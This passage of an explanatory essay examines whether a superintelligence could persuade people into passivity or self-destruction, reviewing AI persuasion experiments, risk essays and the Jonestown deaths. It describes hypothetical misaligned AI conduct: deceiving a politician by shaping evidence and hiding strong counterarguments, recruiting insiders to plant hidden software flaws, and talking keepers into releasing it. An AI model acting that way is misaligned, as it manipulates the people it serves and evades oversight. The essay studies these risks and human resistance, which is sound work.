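# Could a superintelligence persuade people into passivity or collective self-destruction, and how well do people resist persuasion?

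## What the question asks and how influence is measured

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including social ones. As far as anyone knows, no such system exists. One worry is that a future one could get its way by persuading people, without needing weapons or stolen passwords. The question is whether it could, mainly by communicating, lead large numbers of people to give up control of their own affairs or even destroy themselves. Because there is no superintelligence to study, the evidence has to come from how much human persuaders have influenced people in the past and how much today's AI systems influence them now.

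The question covers two outcomes that have little in common. Passivity means that people stop making or contesting decisions that matter to them, though nobody forces them to stop. For example, a town council might let an AI system draft its budget. The drafts are good, and after a few years the councillors approve them unread and residents who could still object no longer come to the meetings. Collective self-destruction means that a group takes part in actions that kill or ruin it, whether by suicide, by war or by destroying what it needs to survive. An example would be a farming community that slaughters its own herds because a prophet told it to.

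The farmers are much harder to persuade than the council. The councillors only have to stop doing something tiresome, and each can do so at their own pace. The farmers all have to act at once, against hunger and habit, and would be ruined by it. So people's readiness to leave decisions to a machine is weak evidence that a machine could persuade them to ruin themselves.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

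In 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the most capable people in almost every field, including "social skills". TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote him in their entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Social skills are the part of the definition most relevant to persuasion. A chess program on a phone can beat a grandmaster but can't calm an angry customer, whereas a superintelligence would far outperform the best human at both.

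Superhuman persuasion is a narrower idea, which means persuading better than the best humans on the same task. It does not imply the power to make any person do any given thing. Even the best door-to-door seller is turned down at most doors. People disagree about whether an AI's advantage could grow without limit.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication they are free to reject. For example, a woman shows her neighbour her heating bills from before and after she insulated her loft, and he books the same firm. Manipulation bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists everyday tactics such as guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. Coercion is influence by force or threat, which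 removes acceptable alternatives. The standard example, also used in Kiener's *Coercion*, is a robber who demands your money or your life.

Researchers who study AI often define persuasion differently. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use the term for any appeal to a person's decision-making that the person can in principle resist, including manipulation. So a "persuasive effect" in an AI experiment usually covers everything in the conversation that influenced people, whether or not it was honest.

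The borders between kinds of influence are blurry, most often because people use facts selectively. A sales pitch can mislead through its choice of facts even if every statement in it is true. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both give the same information, but some evidence suggests that more patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately picks the wording is manipulating the patient. Jones and Bergen conclude that there may be no clear line when someone uses facts selectively to support a case. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) makes the same point about ordinary conversations, many of which mix sound argument with less respectable methods.

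Bribes are hard to classify for a different reason. A bribe is not persuasion, because it does not change anyone's view of the matter. On the usual account it is not coercion either, because people are free to refuse it and it offers to make them better off, whereas a threat proposes to make them worse off. But Kiener reports arguments that some offers coerce. One philosopher's example is an employer who offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing them from finding another. An AI system that controlled jobs or money could make offers of that sort, and its success would then depend little on how well it argued.

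Threats range from manipulation to coercion. Most people would call a friend manipulative if he hinted that he would sulk, while a robber with a gun is coercing his victim. On one view, the two differ only in how much pressure they apply. Threats can also be made in words, so a system that acted "mainly by communicating" could still coerce people, and if its threat were empty it would be deceiving them too.

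Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Some identify it with hidden influence, others with trickery or with pressure, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it. The definition given above is close to one that Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, under which influence is manipulative if it involves either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Its advantage is that it covers both lying and nagging.

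### How an experiment measures persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the method. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged three such ratings to make the score less sensitive to one careless answer. They then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a control conversation with a chatbot about a non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the proposal again.

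Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything but the conversation, including age and stubbornness, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation or from chance. People's answers also change between the two ratings even when nobody argues with them, so the researchers report how much further people moved than those who had the control conversation.

In a hypothetical study, two thousand residents rate a plan to close their high street to cars. Half then discuss the plan with an AI that argues for it, and the other half discuss gardening with the same AI. Three months later, the researchers ask everyone to rate the plan again.

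| Average agreement (0 to 100) | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the plan | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| Discussed gardening | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Scores rose by 12 points among those who discussed the plan and by 2 among the gardeners, who heard no argument, so the effect is 10 percentage points (pp). Three months later, 3 of those 10 points remain, so the persistence of the effect, meaning the share still measurable after a delay, is 30%.

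Ten points is a modest shift for one person. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. How many residents change sides depends on where they started, so a ten-point shift doesn't mean that a tenth of them did. If they all started at 45, the shift would move everyone past the midpoint, whereas no one starting at 20 would reach it.

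Such a number is more trustworthy if the researchers preregistered the study and checked who dropped out. Preregistration means publicly filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that researchers cannot search the results for a flattering comparison and present it as the plan. Dropouts matter because a persuader can look more effective than it was if the people it annoyed leave before the final rating. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants at that stage. In two of their four experiments the losses differed between the groups, but they tested whether this could explain AI's lead over the human persuaders and found that it could not.

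Fewer studies measure whether the effect lasts, though this matters more for the present question. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In the 2026 study, a follow-up that was not preregistered found that the average effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about a seventh of its original size, after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so their figures can't be combined to show how the effect fades over time. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

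Effect sizes from different experiments are comparable only if their control groups were treated similarly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave their control group information cards that leaned towards one side of the topic. Their results show what a conversation with an AI adds to one-sided reading, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used a control group that received no argument. The same chatbot would tend to look less persuasive when compared with the information cards.

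### Opinions and actions, averages and extremes, minutes and months

Influence on opinions and influence on actions need to be measured separately, because one may not predict the other. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Percentage points for actions usually measure the share of people who did something, while those for opinions measure movement along a scale. The versions of the AI that changed views most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

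Those correlations rest on only fifteen and eight versions of the AI, and in the second experiment all eight strategies did about equally well at getting signatures, so the analysis could have missed a modest link. Another result supports the same conclusion, though. Packing the conversation with facts was among the best strategies for changing minds but the worst of the eight at producing signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. A persuader who wants a crowd to act may therefore only need to find people who already partly agree and get them to act. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so it is unknown how far this applies to acts that demand more effort or sacrifice.

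An average also may not reveal that a few people moved very far. In the invented example, an effect of 10 pp could mean that every resident shifted by ten points, or that 200 shifted by fifty and 800 did not shift at all. Researchers can look at subgroups, but a subgroup's figure is also an average, and very unusual people are too rare to show up in it. If one person in 10,000 would follow a chatbot's ruinous advice, an experiment with 2,000 participants would probably include no such person, although there would be about 10,000 of them among a chatbot's 100 million users.

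Ethical limits also keep such people out of experiments. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot justify causing participants real harm, so they measured small stand-ins, such as a minor commitment of money. Evidence about extreme influence comes instead from history and from incidents that nobody designed. The relevant figure depends on the outcome feared. Passivity across a whole society would involve most people, so it should show in averages. Collective self-destruction might require persuading only a few people, if they control weapons or others obey them.

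Then there is time. The political conversations in these experiments typically lasted between 7 and 14 minutes, with a stranger, and the participants were paid. A religious community, an army or a companion chatbot can work on the same person daily for months. Some trials have begun to stretch the contact:

- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.
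- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, a neutral one or none, with twelve conversations over three weeks for those who had an AI.
- *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with Replika, a companion chatbot, against three weeks of word games.

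Long contact with an AI can have effects that a single conversation would not reveal. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to vary how strongly it sought a bond with its user. Over the weeks, people enjoyed emotional conversations less but relied on the AI more. It is therefore a mistake to multiply the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations. That method would predict that ten conversations worth ten points each would move a person from one end of the scale to the other, but later conversations may only repeat what the person has already heard, and part of each effect fades before the next. Repetition might also build a dependence that an opinion scale does not measure. The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, so the effect of a year of daily contact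 is largely guesswork.

### Four questions for every case

Historical cases can include extreme responses, years of contact and actions that require sacrifice, which experiments lack. But they have no control group, and words are seldom the only influence on people's behavior. Four questions help make the cases comparable.

- Who was moved? A thousand people out of a thousand is a different finding from a thousand out of a million, and it matters whether they had sought the persuader out or already half agreed.
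- How far did they go? Saying yes to a survey, giving up savings and giving up one's life are very different distances, and some people turn back later.
- What worked on them besides words? Guards, hunger, isolation, money and the fear of neighbours can all do work that a story later credits to a persuader's gifts. An AI without those means could not count on the same result, and an AI that had them would be exercising more than persuasion.
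- Who resisted? People who heard the same message under the same conditions and refused are the nearest thing history offers to a comparison group. What set them apart, whether a second source of news, an ally or a way out, is the best available clue to what protects people.

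## The argument that a superintelligence could do it, and the objections

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among the abilities through which a machine might gain power. A machine with that ability could recruit human supporters, or talk its keepers into letting it out of a sealed computer. Other writers then asked whether the danger might come before superintelligence. In a 2020 essay listed in the *AI Persuasion* index on the internet forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether "persuasion tools" could bring about an AI takeover without any general AI. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) considered how such systems might work and how likely they were. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, applies the argument to AI advisers in government.

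Taken together, the argument has five premises:

1. Persuasion is a skill, and intelligence improves it. Good persuaders work out what a listener wants and fears and choose their arguments to match, which a more intelligent system should do better.
2. An AI can tailor what it tells each person. A politician has to find words that suit a whole crowd, whereas an AI could read everything a voter has posted online and write for her alone.
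3. An AI can hold millions of conversations at once and learn from all of them.
4. An AI can keep up a relationship for months or years, as a companion, tutor or assistant.
5. An AI can control much of what people read. An assistant that summarises the news also decides what its user never sees.

If these claims are true, a superintelligence could probably influence more people, and more strongly, than any human persuader has, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to influence everyone.

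Greater intelligence plausibly improves persuasion, but nobody knows by how much. AI systems out-persuaded human experts in the four experiments summarised in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), which shows that the best humans are not at the ceiling. The ceiling could still be close. A bright nine-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against her, whereas chess leaves plenty of room above the best humans. Persuasion may be more like noughts and crosses if success depends mostly on luck and the listener's mood. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage would be enough. A commenter on that essay says that evolution shaped human minds much more for persuading one another than for mathematics, in which case AI may have less to gain over people in persuasion than in mathematics.

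Even if there is a low limit to how persuasive anyone can be, an AI would have an advantage over human persuaders because it could present itself differently to each listener. A human has one face, one accent and one temperament, so a salesman who charms one customer may irritate the next. An AI might win over most people without doing better with any of them than the human best suited to persuade that person.

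A superintelligence would also get more practice. Barnes calculates that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats in which people talk to an AI and then report their opinions. But an opinion reported right after a chat may not last or lead to action, so a system trained on these reports might mainly learn to win polite agreement.

Long relationships matter because short contact seems to do little. Barnes notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The propaganda studies she looked at mostly found small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, though people in them often saw only a few minutes of television a week. She thinks friends and partners have much more influence, but says data on this are hard to get. In her view, persuasion today is limited mainly by how many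 hours people can spend on one another, and AI would remove that limit.

The 2026 essay shows how trust and control over information could work together. Its example is a politician who once ignored her AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. Her state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spent hours helping her recover. Later the AI tells her that her longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, a think-tank report, emails from constituents and a remark by her chief of staff all support this claim, and she does not realise that AI shaped much of this evidence. When she asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments it can find.

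No single conversation in this story has to be brilliant. The story does make the strong assumptions that the AI outperforms humans at every remote job and is trying hard to deceive. Even so, the essay claims only that such an AI could convince most people of something slightly outlandish, not that anyone would come to believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

### A forecast from 2021

Barnes put rough probabilities on three kinds of persuasive AI:

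- Highly competent persuasion, 15%. People talk to an AI for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie and can fake videos. About half come away trusting it more than their other sources, for at least a few days.
- A companion, 30%. After some months, about half of its users have an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it can choose the opinions.
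- An assistant, 30%. It is so reliable on everyday matters that about half of its users trust it over their friends on things they can't check. They also let it filter their news.

These figures are her estimates of the chance that about $100 million of extra effort could produce such a system at least a year before AI can make long-term strategic plans, not the chance that AI will ever be this persuasive. She added the timing condition because an AI that could plan that far ahead would have many tools besides persuasion. She also called the numbers "very made-up" and judged the whole threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as that from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, though the two overlap. The order of her estimates is more informative than their size. She thought an AI that gains influence through months of ordinary use was twice as likely as one that wins over people who are on their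 guard.

### How persuasive could an AI become?

People who disagree about "superpersuasion" often have different powers in mind. An online essay ranks these powers, which makes it easier to see where people disagree.

| Level | What the AI could get people to do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Accept a well-supported explanation, but not much that a friend could talk them into | Little, since AI seems to have reached this level |
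| Ordinary human | About as much as a good car dealer or a determined relative could | It has no money, company or status to offer in return |
| Charismatic leader | Take up new goals and devote their lives to a cause | Famous leaders may owe their success to their circumstances |
| Charismatic leader for everyone | The same, with a version suited to each person and all versions working towards one goal | Advertisers and religions already tailor their messages, so finer tailoring may add little |
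| Hypnotic | Some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject, and does not make people harm themselves |
| Arbitrary control | Anything their bodies can do, in response to the right sounds or words | Human brains may be too complex and too chaotic to steer |

The ladder's author would be surprised if AI could go beyond the level of a charismatic leader for everyone. An AI would not need a new kind of influence to get that far. If it could persuade one person as well as history's most persuasive humans did, it could persuade many people that well at once, provided it could reach them.

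Hypnotic influence would be a new kind of influence. Hypnotists already know some rough principles, such as choosing suggestible people and calming them, but this knowledge hasn't given them power over the unwilling. Going beyond this may therefore be much harder. Selling a car is fairly easy when the person wants one and almost impossible when they don't, and there may be no technique for overcoming that unwillingness.

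The argument that an AI could make a person do anything starts from the fact that a brain state precedes every action. If an AI could produce that state, the action would follow. Researchers have done something similar with image-recognition software. If they know its internal settings, they can alter a picture slightly so that the software misreads it. They have also triggered seizures in rats with light, but only after making the rats' neurons sensitive to light and exposing their brains. An AI talking to someone has no such access, so it would have to infer the person's brain state from what they type and change it using only words. A seizure is also a crude breakdown, probably much easier to cause than a deliberate act such as walking across a room to pick up a knife.

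### Ten words, or five million

The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) finds the fear of hostile AI fanciful and has a bet with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about it. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, since Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Caplan has also said that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not put together ten words that would make him kill himself, because words do not work like that.

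He is almost certainly right about the ten words, and few people who worry about AI persuasion would disagree. His example combines a very short message with an extreme act, so it is evidence against arbitrary control but only weak evidence about the lower levels. A few words can make people take great risks if the words fit the situation. A mother who hears "your son has fallen in the river" may jump into dangerous water. She would jump because she loves her son and trusts the speaker, and a persuader with enough time could learn whom she loves and earn her trust.

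A more general form of the objection is that intelligence can't make up for a narrow channel. A superhuman chess program loses to a mediocre player if it may use only half its pieces. Similarly, an AI that could send only 500 words would struggle to talk anyone into killing a relative, because it would learn little about the person and could do little with what it learned. This is a good reason to expect limits on what a confined AI could do in one exchange, but people don't use AI that way. Someone who reads an AI's messages for an hour a day, at 250 words a minute, reads about 5.5 million words in a year and tells it a great deal about themselves in return. The AI can also use voices, images and video, and it may be able to influence the person's friends.

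In "AI-box" role-plays, one volunteer plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, by text, to release it. Results have been mixed, and the games are weak evidence because the players know they are dealing with a human.

Another reply is that persuasion was never meant to cover argument alone. Many people who use the word "superpersuasion" include bribery, blackmail and deception, and some sceptics change their minds when they find this out. An AI could do all of these by sending messages. It might pay a guard to open a door or threaten to publish his medical records. The reply is fair as a warning about danger, but it changes the question, because bribery is not persuasion and blackmail is coercion. A briber also needs money, and a blackmailer has to know a secret or invent a believable one. An AI that succeeded in this way would show how dangerous a clever schemer with money and secrets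 can be, but not that people are easy to persuade.

### Why people are hard to fool

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues coined the term epistemic vigilance for the habits people use to check a claim and its source before accepting it. Their reasoning is evolutionary. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, and they would have exploited listeners who believed everything until those listeners did better by not listening at all. People still listen to one another, so they must have ways of filtering out enough lies to make listening worthwhile. They compare a claim with what they already know, and they consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought, and that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they go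 against what people already believe.

Barnes accepts a version of this argument. She concludes that a stranger people have no reason to trust should find it hard to change how they act, at least in a short conversation. She also mentions MKUltra, a secret CIA research programme on mind control that had little success, though she suspects its staff did not run it very well.

The argument is weaker against an adviser that has earned people's trust. Someone who asks an AI about tax forms, recipes and train times can check the answers, and if they keep turning out right, it is sensible for her to rely on it more. But her trust then spreads to questions she can't check, such as whether a distant war is justified. She has done what a vigilant listener should do, and the AI has still gained the power to mislead her. A second opinion doesn't help either if her friends and her newspaper got their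 information from the same AI. She may also take a long, patient reply as a sign of goodwill, because a person would have to spend time writing one, though an AI can do it with almost no effort.

Vigilance still offers some protection after people have come to trust an AI, because they keep judging what it tells them. The politician could easily believe an AI that told her that her adviser was disloyal, since advisers sometimes are. She would probably react very differently if the same AI told her to poison her family. The more a request conflicts with what people know and want, the more likely they are to ask why the AI is making it. So vigilance should protect people much better against mass suicide than against slowly handing over their decisions. It may offer no protection against the latter, since careful people trust an adviser with a good record.

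### Charisma, luck and resistance

The few people in history who seem to have had extraordinary powers of persuasion may owe their reputations to circumstances. Rasputin gained his hold over the Russian royal family because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son. He had no such hold over the noblemen who murdered him. Dictators had posters on every street corner, and their followers may have wanted that kind of leader before one appeared. If charisma worked in all circumstances, more politicians would probably have risen to power repeatedly in different countries and conditions. If such success depends on timing, an AI could not reproduce it just by being clever.

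*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers that luck can't fully explain what Lenin and Hitler did, because both wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and an AI could wait as well. It could also back many ambitious people at once and focus on those who made progress, so it would not need to know in advance which of them would be lucky.

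The essay admits that most people with such ambitions fail, which is a problem for the plan it describes. An AI that backed a hundred would-be rulers would leave behind dozens of failures, any of whom might reveal the AI's help to the police or a journalist. In the conversation that led to the essay, a friend made the related point that software stays open to an attack until someone repairs it, while people notice when strange things happen and push back. The reply is that revolutions do happen and that some dictators have kept power for life. These examples show that resistance can fail, but not that an AI could predict when it would. An AI that guessed wrong might alert everyone to what it was doing.

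### Would rival AIs protect people?

If several AI systems are equally persuasive, one might expose another's lies. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* says this could help but describes three problems. Systems with different goals might still find it worthwhile to cooperate against people. A rival that wanted to expose a lie might never see it, for example if the lie were in a private memo. And people who watched two expert systems contradict each other might not know what to think. Some would stop trusting AI, others would pick a favourite, and many would assume the disagreement was a glitch. The essay also predicts that those who stop trusting AI would fall behind competitors who don't, because checking everything takes time.

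Rivalry between AI systems helps more against some dangers than others. If one system tells a lie that could get someone killed, every honest system can give a simple warning, and the person needs to believe only one of them. But in a conflict between two countries, rival systems might each work for one side and make both angrier. Rivalry would do little to prevent passivity, because a user who switches to a better assistant is still leaving the decision to an assistant.

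### Why mass suicide is the hardest route

An AI that set out to cause disaster by communicating could take four routes: persuade people to kill themselves, set them against one another, recruit a few who hold key positions, or encourage people to stop making their own decisions. The number of people it would have to influence differs enormously between these routes.

Suicide could end humanity only if nearly everyone chose it. If an AI persuaded 99% of the world's 8 billion people, 80 million would remain, nearly the population of Germany. If it persuaded all but one in a million, 8,000 would remain. To leave no survivors, it would have to persuade every person, including those who are offline or speak rare languages. The survivors would also have seen what happened to everyone else, which would give them strong reason to switch the AI off.

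People have killed themselves together on a much smaller scale, as at Jonestown in 1978, where more than 900 members of an isolated religious community died. Caplan expects fewer people to be willing to die like this in future. He argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that people used to being rich love life too much to die for much of anything. An AI would also have a reason not to try if it still needed people to run power stations and repair computers, because it would soon stop working without them.

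Persuasion to suicide is therefore very unlikely to end humanity, but it could still cause a catastrophe. An AI that persuaded only 1% of people would cause about 80 million deaths.

### Incited conflict

A war can kill people who never believed the propaganda behind it. In a country of 50 million, an AI that won over 1% of the population would have 500,000 supporters. If they were armed, the other 99% would be in danger even if none of them were persuaded. People also have to be persuaded of less to fight than to kill themselves. They only have to believe that others threaten them, which is sometimes true, and most people who start a fight expect to survive it.

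New ways of communicating may have contributed to wars before. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Caplan agreed that the printing press almost certainly caused Europe's wars of religion. He doubted that AI would add much to the upheaval the internet had already caused, partly because he had seen no sign of anyone using AI to write arguments that enraged the other side. But he said he would not be shocked if AI doubled that upheaval, and he accepted that someone might one day start a nuclear war for reasons that made little sense to anybody else. Because few people can order a nuclear attack, the good sense of everyone else might not prevent one.

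### Recruiting a few key people

An AI might need only a handful of helpers if they had the right access. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets, because programmers everywhere use those companies' models to write software. A leader who came to trust an AI completely could let it put hidden flaws into that software. A commenter on the essay imagines a less dramatic case in which a likeable AI brings together five fairly capable people with different skills, who trust one another because they all trust it.

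An AI can have a high chance of finding a recruit even if most people refuse. In an invented example, if it approaches 50 people and each has a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 50 refuse is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so it has a 92% chance of recruiting at least one. But if each person who refuses has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report is about 91%. The AI would improve its odds by choosing its targets carefully and leading up to its request over months, so that there was never a single shocking proposal to report. People could resist better by making it easy to report an approach and by taking reports seriously. Refusing is only part of resistance, because one person who reports the AI can undo what it has achieved with all the others.

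### Passivity

A society can become passive without anyone doing anything extreme. In a town with a nine-member council, an AI could in effect set the budget once five members approved its drafts without reading them, even if the other four studied every page and voted against it. The AI would only have to be useful, not very charismatic, which puts this route near the bottom of the ladder. Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence through many small transfers of this kind.

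A critic commenting on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that "persuasion" is the right word for what it describes. The critic points out that governments have always relied on technical advisers, some of whom exaggerate the dangers in their own field or have political biases, and that these advisers have had influence without destroying democracy. The critic expects AI advisers to be a similar nuisance unless events become too fast or complicated for leaders to follow, even with other advisers arguing the opposite case. Leaders would then be tempted to defer to AI on every question of strategy because it was competent, and its persuasiveness would hardly matter. The essay's author replied that AI advisers would reach far more decision makers than any human adviser and would control more of what those people read.

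The critic has the stronger argument about the word, but the danger remains. If a council defers to an AI that is honest and good at budgets, nobody has manipulated anyone. But the councillors may still lose the ability to notice when the AI makes a mistake or begins to pursue other aims. Once they can no longer judge a budget for themselves, an AI could mislead them without being very persuasive.

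Competition could push people in this direction even if no AI tried to persuade them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, argued that AI systems acting more independently would decide faster and earn more, so companies and governments would feel pressure to hand over more decisions. Caplan replied that they could get almost all the benefits from "pseudo-autonomy", apparently meaning that machines do the work while people keep the final say. He had said earlier that people also control the legal system and can use it to block technologies. These safeguards work only if people keep using them. People could formally keep the final say but approve decisions without reviewing them, as councillors do when they approve a budget they haven't read.

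## Peoples Temple and the deaths at Jonestown, 1978

Peoples Temple was an American church led by a white preacher, Jim Jones. On 18 November 1978 more than 900 of its members died at Jonestown, a settlement they had built in the jungle of Guyana, in South America. By then Jones was using coercion as well as persuasion. He held members' passports, censored their letters and had armed men patrolling the settlement. A third of the dead were children. Many people nevertheless remember the deaths as the story of a man who talked his followers into suicide.

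### From Indianapolis to Guyana

Jones and his wife Marceline, a nurse, founded an interracial church in segregated Indianapolis in 1954. *Peoples Temple and Jonestown in the Twenty-First Century* (Moore, 2022) describes its free meals, food pantry and care homes for the elderly. In 1961 Jones became director of the city's Human Rights Commission, and he and his congregation got several restaurants and a cinema to desegregate. Rebecca Moore is a scholar of religion. Two of her sisters died at Jonestown, and she acknowledges evidence that both helped to plan the deaths.

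After two years in Brazil, Jones announced a vision that nuclear war would destroy Indianapolis, and he urged everyone to move with him to northern California. Estimates of how many went in 1965 range from 40 to 140. *Who Were the Members* (2020), from the Jonestown Institute, an online archive that Moore runs with her husband, puts the number at about 70. The church had perhaps 200 to 300 members at the time, so more than half probably stayed behind. According to the Jonestown Institute (2014), whether members went depended on whether they believed Jones was a prophet.

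In California the Temple grew to several thousand members, 80% to 90% of them Black. It offered them help with welfare claims, legal advice on evictions, health care and shared housing. It also attracted young white graduates who wanted to live out their belief in racial equality. In 1972 it bought buildings in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and by 1976 politicians were courting it. The mayor of Los Angeles shared a stage with Jones, the state senate commended his work, and Jones joined San Francisco's housing authority and soon chaired it. A careful person who asked around before joining the Temple that year would have heard a lot of praise.

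Jones told members that he was God, and most of his miraculous healings were fakes. Eight young members left in 1973, and the Temple's leaders feared that defectors would talk to journalists or the authorities. That year the Temple's board decided to set up a farming settlement in Guyana, and the first settlers began clearing jungle in 1974. In 1977 a critical magazine article, a tax investigation and a custody dispute prompted a rush to leave the United States. Almost a thousand people moved to Jonestown within eight months, into housing meant for half that number.

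The Concerned Relatives, a group of former members and relatives of the settlers, asked Congress to investigate. Leo Ryan, a congressman from California, arrived on 17 November 1978 with journalists and four of the relatives. The first day went well, but a few residents passed notes to reporters saying that they wanted to leave. The next day fifteen people left with Ryan, along with a sixteenth who was only pretending to defect. At an airstrip six miles away, gunmen from Jonestown killed Ryan, three journalists and Patricia Parks, one of the departing residents. Moore (1985) concludes in *The Last To Die* that Jones knew about the ambush in advance.

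Jones gathered the remaining residents and told them that attackers would come and torture or enslave their children, and that it was time to die. They died by poison, the children first. In Georgetown, the capital, another member received the order by radio and killed her three children and herself.

That day, 918 people died: 909 at Jonestown, five at the airstrip and four in Georgetown. The Jonestown Institute's *Why are there differences in the final death toll* explains that 914 of them belonged to the Temple and the other four were Ryan and the three journalists. Of the dead at Jonestown, 304 were under eighteen, according to the Jonestown Institute's *1978*.

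### How Jones gained control

Jones added his methods of control over about thirteen years and imposed the harshest only after people had moved abroad. Newcomers to the Temple in San Francisco did not have to give up their passports or rehearse their deaths.

The group's isolation began with its move to California in 1965. Membership had fallen sharply while Jones was in Brazil, and Moore thinks he learned from this to control his followers more tightly. They depended on him more once they were living among strangers, many of whom disliked an interracial group.

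Public confession and punishment began soon after the move. At meetings called catharsis sessions, members admitted to faults such as chewing gum, or buying a baseball ticket with money that could have gone to the church. They made up many of their confessions, including sexual ones, because they knew what was expected of them. Even a false confession gave the group something to hold against the person. Members punished one another, including with beatings and forced boxing matches. At a meeting in 1976, when some people wanted to give a twelve-year-old girl 25 blows for insulting a teacher and others wanted 50, the girl suggested 35.

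Members gave up their property in stages. In the late 1960s they began to share houses and work. Then, under pressure from one another, many donated their homes and jewellery, and in San Francisco perhaps a hundred handed over their entire pay in return for food, lodging and health care. When members arrived in Jonestown, they gave up their remaining money, their belongings and their passports. Anyone who quit in San Francisco might have to start again with nothing. Anyone who wanted to leave Jonestown also had no money for the journey home.

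Jones also faked threats to the group. He staged an attempt on his own life in 1972, and in September 1977 he staged what the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Peoples Temple Timeline* calls a "six-day siege", during which residents of Jonestown believed they were under attack. This was manipulation, because he deceived people about the danger they were in and then offered to protect them from it.

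Jones separated couples and took children from their parents, and a committee decided who could date whom. The move to Guyana also cut members off from their relatives at home. Another committee let only cheerful letters out and censored or withheld incoming mail. Yet most residents had family in Jonestown: a demographic study by the Jonestown Institute found that only about 240 of roughly a thousand had none. A mother who wanted to escape had to leave her family behind or persuade them to come, and any of them might report her.

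News from outside came mainly through Jones. He read out reports from Soviet and Eastern European news agencies and added his own commentary, some of it about events that had never happened. In California, members could have checked his claims against a newspaper or a neighbour's opinion.

Exhaustion came last. Many residents did heavy farm work, and drills against imaginary invaders woke them at night. Anyone caught shirking or stealing food got more work and less to eat. The Jonestown Institute says such conditions began only after Jones moved there in 1977 and became severe in 1978. The first settlers had been hopeful, and some thought they were building a utopia.

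By 1978 Jonestown also had a security team of 39 people. The men patrolled, while most of the women did administrative work. The team was supposed to protect residents from attack, but it also punished people who wanted to go home. Odell Rhodes, a teacher who survived, testified that guards had beaten a man for this on Jones's orders.

### Rehearsing mass death

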